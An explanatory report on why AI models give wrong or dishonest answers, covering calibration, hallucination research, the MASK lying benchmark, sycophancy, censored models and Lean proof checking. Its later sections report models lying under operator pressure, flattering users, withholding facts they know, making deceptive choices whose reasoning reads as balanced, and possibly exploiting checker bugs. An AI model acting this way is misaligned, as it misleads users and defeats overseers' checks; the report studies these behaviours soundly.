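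Developers can correct overconfidence afterwards with a formula fitted to questions whose answers they know. *Temperature scaling* converts a confidence *c* to log-odds, log(*c* / (1 − *c*)), divides by a positive constant, and converts back. Any confidence above 50% has positive log-odds, which stay positive after the division, so the corrected figure also stays above 50%. This method therefore can't fix a model that reports high confidence but is right only a quarter of the time. *Platt scaling* also adds a constant, which can bring the figure below 50%. It reduced the smallest Gemma model's calibration error on the science questions from 69 points to 3. But that model was right only 26% of the time, and its confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Its corrected confidence was about one in four for each answer, which is well calibrated, but a user could do as well by picking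 options at random.

Shen also looked for a confidence cut-off above which a model could answer alone and be wrong at most 20% of the time. Only three of the 22 pairings of a model with a test had a cut-off that met this limit with 95% assurance, and none had one that met a 10% limit. Cut-offs chosen on the science questions also failed on TruthfulQA, where Llama 3.1 8B's error rate exceeded the limit by about 30 percentage points.

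### What these scores leave out

AA-Omniscience tests memory, but many people use chatbots that can search the web. Search should fix many of the mistakes, though a model still needs enough knowledge to choose the right search terms. The launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), gives the example of a question about MCP (Model Context Protocol), a way of connecting models to other software. A model without this knowledge might search for "Multi Client Persistence". A model that can detect gaps in its knowledge can also search when it would otherwise have guessed.

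The questions also have short, separate answers, whereas a report or a legal memo contains many claims. If a document makes 20 claims and each has a 96% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 44%. At 87% per claim, it is about 6%. These figures are only a rough guide because mistakes in a real document tend to cluster, as when one misread source spoils several claims. Still, a model that seems reliable on single questions can produce documents that nearly always contain a mistake. For some legal tasks, Artificial Analysis uses a stricter rule, under which a document with even one material hallucination gets no credit.

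The questions also don't resemble what most people ask. Jackson and colleagues chose them to be hard, wrote them all in English, and took many of them from American and British sources. Suppose nine in ten of a user's questions are so easy that Fable always gets them right, and the tenth is as hard as the test. Fable would be wrong on about 1 in 100 of that user's questions, compared with 12 in 100 on the test. Someone who asks mostly about Hungarian land law might see far more mistakes than the test suggests. The best model can also depend on the subject. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, GPT-5.1 in business and Grok 4 in health.

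People who often ask a model about one subject can test it with 30 questions whose answers they already know, of the kind and difficulty they usually ask, and count the right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Thirty questions are enough to expose a model that is wrong a quarter of the time, but not to show that a model is safe to leave unchecked. A model that is wrong on 9% of such questions still has about a 6% chance of making no mistakes in 30.

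## Predicting where a more capable model will still be wrong

A test score shows how many questions a model got wrong, but not whether it will get a particular question wrong. The question's subject and wording can give a clue, because confident errors have a handful of causes and each tends to affect a recognisable kind of question. Some of these errors become much rarer as models improve, but others barely decline.

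### Falsehoods that people repeat

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) argue in *TruthfulQA* that a larger language model should make fewer errors of some kinds but might make more of others. GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, gave 14,812 as the product of 1,241 and 123, which is 152,643. They attribute this error to GPT-3 having learned too little about multiplication, which a larger model should do better. GPT-3's largest version also answered that anyone who smashes a mirror will have seven years of bad luck. In their account, it had learned how people usually finish that sentence, so a larger model might be more likely to give the same false answer.

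To test this, Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions that some people answer falsely, on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" passed. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, against 94% for a human participant. The largest models were generally the least truthful. The biggest model in the GPT-Neo/J family, for example, was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. Larger models did better on questions that kept the same form but involved no misconception, so odd phrasing probably didn't cause their lower scores. The 58% understates how truthful the best model would be in ordinary use, because Lin and colleagues discarded many questions that GPT-3 consistently got right.

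Post-training has since reduced errors of this kind, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). By January 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human performance on a two-choice version of the test, according to *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*. But scores on the multiple-choice versions are poor evidence of truthfulness. TurnTrout (2025) reports in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the older version without seeing the questions. On the two-choice version, a classifier in *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) told true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time, where chance would give 50%. It used only six surface features of an answer, such as its length and the number of negations. Negation helped most, perhaps because true answers about myths often deny them.

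These flaws also weaken the largest recent study of whether size itself hurts truthfulness. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) compared 63 base models (pretrained only) from 16 families. In most families, better reasoning went with lower truthfulness among the smaller models and higher truthfulness among the larger ones. The turning point ranged from 0.12 billion to 7 billion parameters across families. Truthfulness did not fall at any size in Phi and Qwen3, two families whose developers had selected the training text more carefully.

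That is a good reason to doubt that growth by itself makes models less truthful, but the exact pattern is uncertain. Amin's correlation of −0.989 between reasoning and truthfulness comes from only eight models in one family. The estimated turning point for that family could be anywhere from 2.9 to 13.4 billion parameters, a range that extends past its largest model, which has 12 billion. The truthfulness scores come from the older multiple-choice test. Amin also reports that abilities rise together in today's leading models, but those scores measure coding and science, not truthfulness.

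Famous myths are now fairly safe to ask about, partly because so many people have debunked them in writing. The remaining risk is probably greatest for falsehoods that nobody has corrected in print, such as a mistaken belief within a trade about which glue survives frost.

### Facts that appear only once

Adam Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

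The explanation rests on a method, going back to Alan Turing, for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a model learns birthdays from a large pile of notices, and one notice in five is about somebody who appears in the pile only once. Then about one in five further notices from the same source should be about somebody who isn't in the pile. Birthdays follow no pattern, so for those people the model can only guess, with one chance in 365 of being right. This holds even if the model has memorised every notice in the pile. Facts that appear once matter because they indicate how many facts are missing.

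Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, turn this into a bound. Let *N* be the number of training examples, *s* the share of them that are facts appearing exactly once, and *m* the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, which is 364 for birthdays. Then, with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

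The third term allows for chance in which examples the model saw. The last, δ, measures miscalibration, which pretraining tends to make small. With 100 million examples, *s* at 20% and δ near zero, the lower bound on the error rate is 20% − 0.5% − 1.5%, or about 18%. With a million examples it falls below 8%, and with ten thousand the formula gives no minimum. The popular version of the result, that if 20% of facts appear once the error rate is at least 20%, is therefore only an approximation for very large training sets.

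The bound also depends on several assumptions. Each right answer must be random and unrelated to the others, and there must be only one way to write it. The training text must contain no errors, and its questions must come in the same proportions as the questions people later ask. Kalai and colleagues admit that this last assumption is unrealistic, but they expect even more errors when it fails.

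Most importantly, the floor applies to a model that answers about as readily as its training text does. Because "I don't know" is a valid reply, a model can get below the floor by abstaining more often, which makes δ large. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program with a database of answers and a calculator that never hallucinates because it replies "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* therefore rejects the idea that hallucinations are inevitable, but says that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer.

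More training text doesn't eliminate errors on rare facts. A fact that appeared once in a small collection may appear five times in a larger one, but the larger collection also contains new facts that appear once. Models seldom get capital cities wrong but are much less reliable on a local councillor's birthday. Rarity doesn't explain every error, though. Models have often invented references to books and articles, even though real references usually appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks are worse than databases at storing such details.

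### Requests that take something false for granted

People may ask a model how to use something that doesn't exist. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 open-weight models 270 programming requests they had written, nearly all of them impossible for any correct program to satisfy as worded. Some required breaking a known mathematical limit, such as by counting exactly how many different items a stream contains while using a fixed amount of memory. Others named a plausible software package or feature that nobody has published. The table shows how often the models made something up instead of pointing out the problem.

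| Size of model (parameters) | Known impossibilities | Invented packages and features | Invented JavaScript and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% | 85% |

The argument about rare facts may explain the difference. Textbooks repeatedly explain the famous impossibility results, and one result rules out every program of a certain kind. No such rule separates real package names from invented ones. The invented name "dotenv-vault-lite" sounds as plausible as hundreds of real ones, and 16 of the 17 models treated it as real. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest of them, supplied an installation command, a list of options and a security tip. This can cause harm because an attacker can register the invented name and wait for developers to install the attacker's package.

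The models in the table differ in age and training as well as size. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models are a cleaner comparison of size because they share a training recipe. The larger has nearly six times as many parameters, yet both made things up on 46% of all requests. The larger model did slightly better on impossibilities (26% against 30%) and no better on invented packages and features (80% against 79%). MiniMax-M3 was the exception on invented packages and features, making things up on only 31% of those requests. But on 28 of its 361 prompts, it used its whole output allowance on reasoning and never answered.

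Models were also better at spotting requests that looked odd. When a request misspelled the name of a real package, they made something up only 14% of the time, compared with 94% for invented JavaScript packages with nothing visibly wrong. They also made things up more often when the user asked for an example for internal documentation (64%) than when the user claimed to be learning the language (43%). Dasu and colleagues didn't test asking first whether a package exists, though that question would at least not assume that it does.

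These findings are for open-weight models answering from memory. A coding agent that looks up each name in the official registry should catch most invented packages. It would still miss some cases, because models sometimes write ordinary working code and attach the invented name to it. More caution needn't make the models useless. Dasu and colleagues gave the same models 91 similar requests that could be met, and they wrongly refused only once in 1,547 tries.

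### Marking that rewards a guess

Developers could train models to say "I don't know" about rare facts and invented packages, but they also want high scores on public tests. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model has probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns zero, so even guessing a birthday with a 1 in 365 chance of being right raises the expected score.

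Now suppose a wrong answer costs *L* points. The expected score from answering is *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*, which is above zero only when

*p* > *L* / (1 + *L*)

If a wrong answer loses one point, the model should answer when its confidence is above 50%. A three-point penalty raises that threshold to 75%, and a nine-point penalty raises it to 90%. The net score on AA-Omniscience deducts one point for a wrong answer, so an answer with a 51% chance of being right still raises the expected score.

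Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. They then tested how such scoring could discourage a useful safeguard, in which a model answers twice, compares the two answers, and abstains if they disagree. They gave 4,326 short factual questions to four leading models of 2025, with and without this safeguard.

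The safeguard cut wrong answers for every model, but it also cut right ones. Grok 4's accuracy fell from 49% to 36%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have dropped the safeguard. With a one-point charge for wrong answers, Grok 4's average score rose from 0.02 to 0.21, and the other three models also gained. When the questions stated how they would be marked, the safeguard improved all four models' scores, even on accuracy alone. (There the instructions told the models never to abstain, so they used the second answer to pick the better of the two.)

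The models abstained more when the question included a higher confidence threshold, so users may benefit from writing "answer only if you are at least 90% sure". But the models didn't adjust nearly enough. When each wrong answer lost three or nine points and the question included the equivalent threshold, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" to every question.

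Most of the team worked at OpenAI. Their experiment shows that accuracy scores can make a good safeguard look bad, but it doesn't establish their claim that developers would train less overconfident models if the main benchmarks changed.

The 2024 *Nature* paper *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* had already found that larger models became more capable while also giving confident wrong answers. This no longer describes the best systems, since Gemini 4 Argon combines wide knowledge with very little guessing, but other leading models still guess often.

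### Mistakes that the model goes on to defend

A language model writes its answer one piece at a time, and each piece depends on what it has already written. If someone asks whether 8,633 is prime and the model begins with "Yes", it may then support that answer by stating that 89 doesn't divide 8,633. In a fresh conversation, the same model might correctly say that it does.

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) built three sets of questions that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often answered wrongly and then justified with a false explanation. ChatGPT could recognise 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 could recognise 87%, so the models often had the information they needed to reject what they had written.

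*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, July 2026) measured how errors build up over long answers in three families of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. A version of Claude with web search checked the models' claims. On one set of questions, the smallest model in the Qwen3 family got about 63% of claims wrong at the start of an answer, and the largest about 11%. By the end of the answer, the error rate had risen by 14% in the smallest model, to roughly 72%, and by 153% in the largest, to roughly 28%.

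The title is therefore misleading, because the larger model's answers got worse faster but contained fewer errors throughout. After a single mistake, the larger model's error rate also rose by a greater proportion but stayed below the smaller model's. In the smallest Qwen3 model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one (80% compared with 74%). In the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 1.71 times as likely (about 50% compared with about 29%).

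Some of this clustering may come from the subject, since two neighbouring claims about an obscure person are both likely to be wrong. Chakrabarti reduced this problem by looking only at answers that mixed true and false claims. A further experiment gives better evidence that one error leads to another. Chakrabarti used a stronger model to guide the original model's choice of words between a false claim and the next claim. This prevented 21% to 60% of the second false claims. The method requires running the stronger model alongside, so it is more useful for studying the problem than for fixing it. Chakrabarti also switched off the models' reasoning mode, which might have let them notice a bad start before committing to it.

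A long answer written from memory is risky when its later parts depend on an early claim. The models' own uncertainty is a poor warning. A common measure of it, based on how much the meaning varies when the model answers again, was 28% to 34% lower for follow-on errors than for the first error in a run. It is safer to ask about the early claim in a new conversation that doesn't contain the original answer.

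### Training a model to admit doubt

If bad incentives cause much of the guessing, changing the rewards used in training should reduce it. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tried this on a small model with four billion parameters. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training makes the kinds that earn high rewards more likely.

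Their first attempt, which followed the threshold rule directly, failed. Each training question included the level of confidence the model needed to answer, and wrong answers lost the matching number of points. The model abstained too often, even when the instructions allowed any guess, and it hardly reacted to changes in the threshold.

They had more success when the model stated a confidence *p* with each answer and received a reward of 2*p* − *p*² if it was right and −*p*² if it was wrong. If the true chance of being right is *q*, the expected reward is 2*pq* − *p*², which is highest when *p* equals *q*. On average, a model with a 30% chance of being right gains 0.09 points if it states 30% but loses 0.27 if it states 90%. It can also earn more by getting more answers right, so the reward doesn't encourage it to give up. The user can choose a confidence threshold afterwards and ignore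 any answer below it.

Wu and colleagues trained the small model on mathematics problems and tested it on harder ones. They measured how much the ratio of right to wrong answers improved when a model could abstain. The logarithm of that ratio rose by 0.806 for the small model and 0.207 for GPT-5. If the logarithms are natural, the ratio itself rose about 2.2-fold and 1.2-fold, respectively. These gains are relative to each model's own starting point, so they don't mean that the small model solved more problems.

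The training also seemed to carry over to factual questions, where the small model's calibration error was similar to that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the small model got far fewer of these questions right, so it may have achieved this simply by stating low confidence nearly every time.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, doubt that abstention alone can solve hallucination. They argue that models have become more accurate on factual questions mostly by learning more facts, without getting much better at telling what they know from what they don't. Published methods for estimating a model's confidence typically score a right answer above a wrong one 70% to 85% of the time. The researchers simulated a model that got a quarter of its answers wrong and whose confidence scores ranked right answers above wrong ones 71% of the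 time. To cut its error rate to 5% by abstaining, it had to withhold 52% of its right answers. If the scores ranked answers correctly 85% of the time, it would still have to withhold about 28%.

Argon shows that a developer can train a leading model to guess very little, but it doesn't show how many right answers the model withholds as a result. Yona and colleagues would rather have the model give its best answer and say how unsure it is. "I think it was 1931, but I'm not certain" is more useful than no answer to someone who can check the date. The doubt has to vary with the answer, so they propose that a model should sound less confident the more likely it is to give a different answer if asked again.

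This would flag the three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai, but not a falsehood that the model has learned thoroughly and repeats every time. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and accept that only better knowledge will remove them.

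## Finding out whether a model says what it believes

Better knowledge can correct a model's mistakes, but it doesn't help when the model has the right answer and gives a different one. The company running a chatbot may have told it to defend a product, the user may have made it obvious which answer they wanted, or the developer may have trained the model to avoid the subject. Marking answers right or wrong can't reveal these influences, so a tester also has to find out how the model answers without them.

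### How MASK tests for lying

The MASK benchmark compares what a model says under pressure with what it says without any. Ren and colleagues wrote 1,500 examples and published 1,000 of them. Each concerns a claim with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. (It was 11.4%.)

The tester first asks the model about the claim three times in a neutral way. For yes-or-no claims, the tester also asks two related questions to check whether the model's answers are consistent. If the answers conflict, the model counts as having no belief about the claim, so it can't lie about it.

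In a separate conversation, the tester gives the model a reason to say something false. The instructions might make it a spokesperson who must protect an organisation's image. Another language model then reads both sets of replies and records the model's position on the claim in each, and a program compares the two positions. If they differ, the model has lied. A vague reply or a refusal counts as evasion. The comparison doesn't use the true answer, so an honest mistake doesn't count as a lie.

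Ren and colleagues tested 30 models, which lied in roughly 20% to 60% of cases. The table shows four of them. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Accuracy | Honest | Lied | Neither | Honest share of clear answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82% | 47% | 27% | 26% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 21% | 46% | 33% | 32% |
| Grok 2 | 73% | 14% | 63% | 23% | 18% |
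| Llama 3.2 1B | 23% | 14% | 13% | 73% | 52% |

GPT-4o knew nearly as much as Claude 3.7 Sonnet but lied far more often. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to score lower on honesty (−0.60).

The fall is less alarming than it looks, because the honesty score is 100% minus the share of lies, so a model can score well by knowing very little. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model in the table, lied least because it seldom gave two clear answers to compare. When Ren and colleagues left out the examples where a model had no belief, the correlation weakened. It disappeared when they also counted a model as lying if it lied even once in ten attempts. They are confident that honesty does not improve with scale, but not that it gets worse.

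### Whether playing a part is lying

A model told to speak for a company might seem to be playing a role rather than lying, like an actor who claims to be the Prince of Denmark. On this view, MASK measures obedience rather than honesty.

Ren and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by leaving out openly fictional scenarios and silly claims, such as that the Moon is made of cheese. Most prompts also pressure the model without ordering it to make a false claim. Such orders appear in about 15% of the prompts on widely known facts and about half of those asking for false statistics. The researchers also asked GPT-4o, outside its role, whether its earlier statement had been true, and its replies agreed with the benchmark's verdict in 84% of cases.

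This last check shows that GPT-4o could usually tell that its statement was false, but an actor could also tell that a scripted line was false. Ren and colleagues assumed an intent to mislead when they wrote the scenarios and didn't test for it separately. Some of their prompts ask the model to continue an article that already contains a falsehood, which is closer to ghostwriting than to lying to a user. Role-play might even change what a model believes for the length of the conversation. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) took this possibility seriously when they designed the tests in *Did you lie?*.

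So the objection is partly right about the word "lying", but users can be harmed whether or not the word applies. Suppose an airline's hidden instructions lead its chatbot to tell a customer that a ticket can't be refunded, when it would otherwise have said that it can. The customer still loses the money. MASK is still useful because it measures how easily instructions override what a model would otherwise say, and a chatbot's owner can write instructions that users never see.

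### Newer models are not uniformly more honest

Scale AI, which helped build MASK, runs a leaderboard that uses 500 unpublished questions, so developers can't train their models on them. In October 2026, honesty scores on the leaderboard, Scale Labs' *MASK*, ranged from about 42% to 96%. Among 2025 models, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95% with reasoning switched on, while DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 53%.

Developers have a lot of influence over these scores. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that training the model to be honest reduced lying. Earlier that year, xAI had released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that this exceeded the company's own limit of 50%. xAI reported the rate in the model card published with the release, but wrote that it was not a serious concern because the company did not expect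 the model to be widely used as a general assistant.

Honesty can also fall as capability rises. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 95.4% on MASK, up from 90.3% for the earlier Opus 4.6. But the *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, reports a lower honesty rate than for any Claude model since Mythos Preview. (Mythos 5.1 is the same model as the publicly available Fable 5.1, with looser safeguards.) Mythos 5.1 was more likely to follow a *system prompt*, the standing instructions a chatbot's operator writes, into claiming, for example, that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. Its written reasoning described the claims as false but "low-harm".

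Compared with most MASK results, that reasoning is better evidence that the model knew the truth when it said something else. It also suggests that the new lies were mostly about subjects where few people would be fooled. In a separate test, Mythos 5.1 was less sycophantic than its predecessors, so a model can become more compliant with its operator's instructions while flattering its users less.

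### Learning to agree from users' ratings

People who rate answers sometimes prefer agreement to accuracy, and training can pass that preference on to the model. OpenAI saw this on a large scale in April 2025 after updating GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT.

The update of 25 April added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Before the launch, some testers felt the model was slightly "off", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!* But nobody had told them to look for sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update after a small number of users gave it good ratings in a trial.

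ChatGPT then began praising almost any idea a user proposed, including harmful ones, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). By 29 April OpenAI was withdrawing the update. In its first statement, quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The new reward had weakened other rewards that had kept sycophancy in check.

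The buttons were probably not the only cause. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* says that the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and that changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause the sycophancy. Like the buttons, the trial measured whether users liked the replies, and people tend to like being agreed with. The favourable trial result, which was the company's main evidence for the update, was therefore partly a product of the sycophancy.

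### One model, two disputants

The builder and client who disagreed about a late house extension could each consult the same chatbot. The client writes, "My builder is blaming the rain for being three weeks late. That's just an excuse, isn't it?" The builder writes, "I lost most of October to rain and my client won't accept it. Surely that counts as exceptional weather?" A sycophantic model agrees with both, so each returns to the argument with what looks like an independent opinion, and they are further from settling it.

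Neither has to lie for this to happen. The client leaves out the rain and the builder leaves out the late roof tiles, so even a model that isn't sycophantic would be answering two different questions. Sycophancy makes this worse, and so does what psychologists call *truth-bias*, the tendency to believe that a statement is honest whether or not it is. Early language models judged 67% to 99% of statements to be honest, often a higher share than people do.

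*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes a 2025 study of 4,800 veracity judgements, which compared models that reason before answering with models that don't. The reasoning models had an average truth-bias (the share of statements a model judges honest) of 59.3%, against 71.0% for the others, though the gap varied between models. If half of 100 statements are lies, a model that calls 71 of them honest must have accepted at least 21 lies. At 59.3%, the minimum is about nine. A model that accepts this many lies is a poor judge of which disputant is telling the truth, especially when it hears from only one.

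Some kinds of pressure work better than others. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), models gave way more often when the user invoked an authority. They also gave way more often when their original answer had been wrong, perhaps because they were less sure of it. Some of these changes were therefore improvements, but a fair number replaced a right answer with a wrong one. A user who has just talked a model round can't tell which has happened. (A skilful legal argument can sway a model too.)

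### Whether reasoning makes models more honest

The best evidence that a model says what it believes comes from Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Lie*. They gave models dilemmas in which being honest means losing something. In one, a manager praises the user for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake means losing a raise of anywhere from $1,000 to $100,000. The model had to recommend either owning up or keeping quiet. Sometimes it had to choose immediately, and sometimes it first wrote out its reasoning in up to 64 sentences.

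When the models chose immediately, they favoured honesty about 80% of the time. Reasoning first made the honest choice more likely in every model family, and longer reasoning generally helped more. People, by contrast, tend to become less honest when they have time to deliberate.

The arguments in the reasoning don't fully explain the improvement. Yuan and colleagues removed the final decision from a set of these texts and had another model, Gemini 3 Flash, predict it. Gemini predicted correctly about 97% of the time when the decision was honest, but only about 53% of the time, hardly better than chance, when it was deceptive. The reasoning before a deceptive choice often read like a balanced list of pros and cons, so someone checking a model's reasoning for dishonesty could easily miss it.

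Rewording the dilemma or running it again also reversed deceptive choices much more often than honest ones. This is partly expected, because a model that is usually honest will tend to choose honesty on a second try. But when the researchers checked the model's preferred choice after each sentence of its reasoning, they also found that it stayed with the honest option for longer stretches than with the deceptive one.

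These tests concern advice about moral dilemmas, and results for factual statements are mixed. On Scale's leaderboard, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 82% with reasoning and 72% without. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 50% at low reasoning effort and 47% at high effort, a difference within the margin of error. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* compared pairs of models from three laboratories and found that the reasoning models drifted towards the user's view under pressure as much as the others.

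One explanation is that the pressure biases the model's reasoning. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested five models on questions about images while a user pushed for a wrong answer. On one set of medical images, up to 95.7% of the reasoning was sycophantic when the pressure continued over several messages. Longer reasoning didn't consistently help. On a task that needed a lot of reasoning, showing the model the reasoning it had written without pressure corrected most of the sycophantic answers. It therefore seems safer to let a model reason before it learns what the user thinks than to ask it to reason for longer afterwards.

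### Models trained to withhold facts

MASK treats a model's answer to a neutral question as its belief. This fails if training has taught the model to answer even neutral questions falsely. Several Chinese developers have trained models to censor politically sensitive subjects, including the Falun Gong movement, China's policies towards the Uyghurs and the 1989 protests in Tiananmen Square. If such a model always gives the official version, MASK will record that version as its belief and score the model as honest.

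In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked two models from the Qwen3 family 90 questions on 12 sensitive subjects and compared the answers with more than 1,500 facts. The models often refused or gave false answers, but occasionally they answered correctly. Over ten attempts per question, the smaller model's answers included 26% of the facts. After further training that encouraged honesty in general, its answers included 73%. That training contained nothing about the sensitive subjects, so the facts must already have been in the model.

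The questions were those Qwen3 had answered worst out of 960, so the percentages don't describe how it handles Chinese politics in general. Also, an American model produced the list of facts, and another American model checked it. Still, the jump from 26% to 73% is hard to explain unless the model had been withholding information. Switching reasoning on made no significant difference to honesty, and no method removed every false answer.

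When Casademunt and colleagues showed the models their own answers as if another model had written them, the models picked out the false ones nearly as well as an uncensored model did. Asking them directly whether their last reply contained anything inaccurate was less reliable. The smaller model answered yes more often after truthful replies than after false ones. More generally, Cooney and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute conclude that today's lie detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

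### Asking from both sides

A user can apply MASK's method without any special software, by asking the same question in separate conversations and changing only the pressure. For the late extension, the client could begin with a neutral version:

"A builder finished a house extension 20 days late. It rained on 11 days in October, and the roof tiles also arrived late. How many days of the delay were probably due to rain?"

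This version doesn't reveal who is asking or which answer would be welcome. It leaves out words such as "excuse" and "surely" and includes both sides' main facts. The client should attach the same delivery notes and messages each time, and turn off any memory feature, since the chatbot may otherwise recall an earlier complaint about the builder. It's worth asking this version three times, as MASK does. If the answers are eight, three and eleven days, the model has no settled view.

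The client then starts two more conversations with the same facts, one putting the case as the client would and the other as the builder would. Suppose the neutral answer is eight days. If the other two answers are also about eight, the model probably isn't just agreeing with whoever asks. If the client's version produces three days and the builder's produces eleven, neither reply is worth showing to the other side. The neutral answer is still the best available guess at what the model believes, but the client should check the delivery notes before relying on it.

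The client should compare the reasons as well as the totals. If the late tiles matter in one reply and are missing from another, the client should ask about them next. Asking in a new, neutral conversation is better than replying "Are you sure?", which can make a model drop a correct answer without new evidence. To check an answer the model has already given, the client can paste it into a new conversation as somebody else's work and ask what is wrong with it.

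If both parties are willing, they can write the neutral version together and agree on it before anyone submits it. This also helps to include the facts that each would have left out. These methods won't expose a falsehood that the model repeats however the question is worded, whether it learned the falsehood from its training text or its developer trained it to say it. On a subject that a developer or government has reason to censor, the user needs a source outside that developer's control.

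## Checking an answer you could not have produced yourself

Asking a question from both sides can show that a model is fitting its answer to the user, but a model that gives everyone the same answer may still be wrong. Someone who couldn't have worked out the answer needs another way to check it. The best way is a verifier, which works even if the model is dishonest. Most questions have no verifier, so people use weaker checks, such as asking several models or having two models argue.

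### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics precisely enough that a computer can check it. It was introduced in 2013 (Simons Foundation, *From Trust to Verification*, 2026). It is the most popular language of its kind among mathematicians, and its library, Mathlib, already holds many checked results (Taylor, *Lean for the working mathematician*, 2026).

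Suppose someone wants to prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even. They define "even" as twice some whole number, so the two numbers are 2*m* and 2*n*. They then supply *m* + *n* as the whole number whose double is the sum. A small program called the kernel confirms that 2*m* + 2*n* equals 2(*m* + *n*). It accepts a step only if the step follows from the axioms, a definition or an earlier result, regardless of whether a professor or a language model wrote the proof, or whether the writer was trying to cheat.

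On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to read in a day, but Lean's users certified it as correct a day later.

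*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) gives four reasons to trust Alpöge's proof. The formal statement of the hypothesis was part of Mathlib, where experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly Mathlib's statement. Several separately written checkers accepted the proof. Nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit Alpöge's result, because it was older than the proof. Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had already described a formal statement.

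The separate checkers matter because Lean is itself a program and can have bugs. One past bug affected its soundness, meaning its ability to reject false proofs, and a model under pressure to get a proof accepted might exploit such a bug. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound. Another, written in Rust, checked the whole proof in about 28 minutes (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

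Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose model had found the proof, as did Rubinstein (2026) in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. The checkers decided whether the proof was right; using Claude would be worrying if it had made that decision. Rubinstein also published the scripts so that anyone can repeat the run, and other people got the same result.

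The checks show that the hypothesis is true but don't explain why. Rubinstein is writing an explanation in ordinary mathematical language, with help from three AI systems. The draft of 22 November was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen assumptions that it didn't prove outright.

### What a person still has to read

A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what somebody intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. A careless version in Lean lets *a*, *b* and *c* be any natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. That version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles the statement, because it allows false statements to be written.

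This mistake would become apparent when nobody could prove the theorem. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If a slip required *n* to be both above 3 and below 3, no number would qualify, so the theorem would be trivially true and Lean would accept a very short proof.

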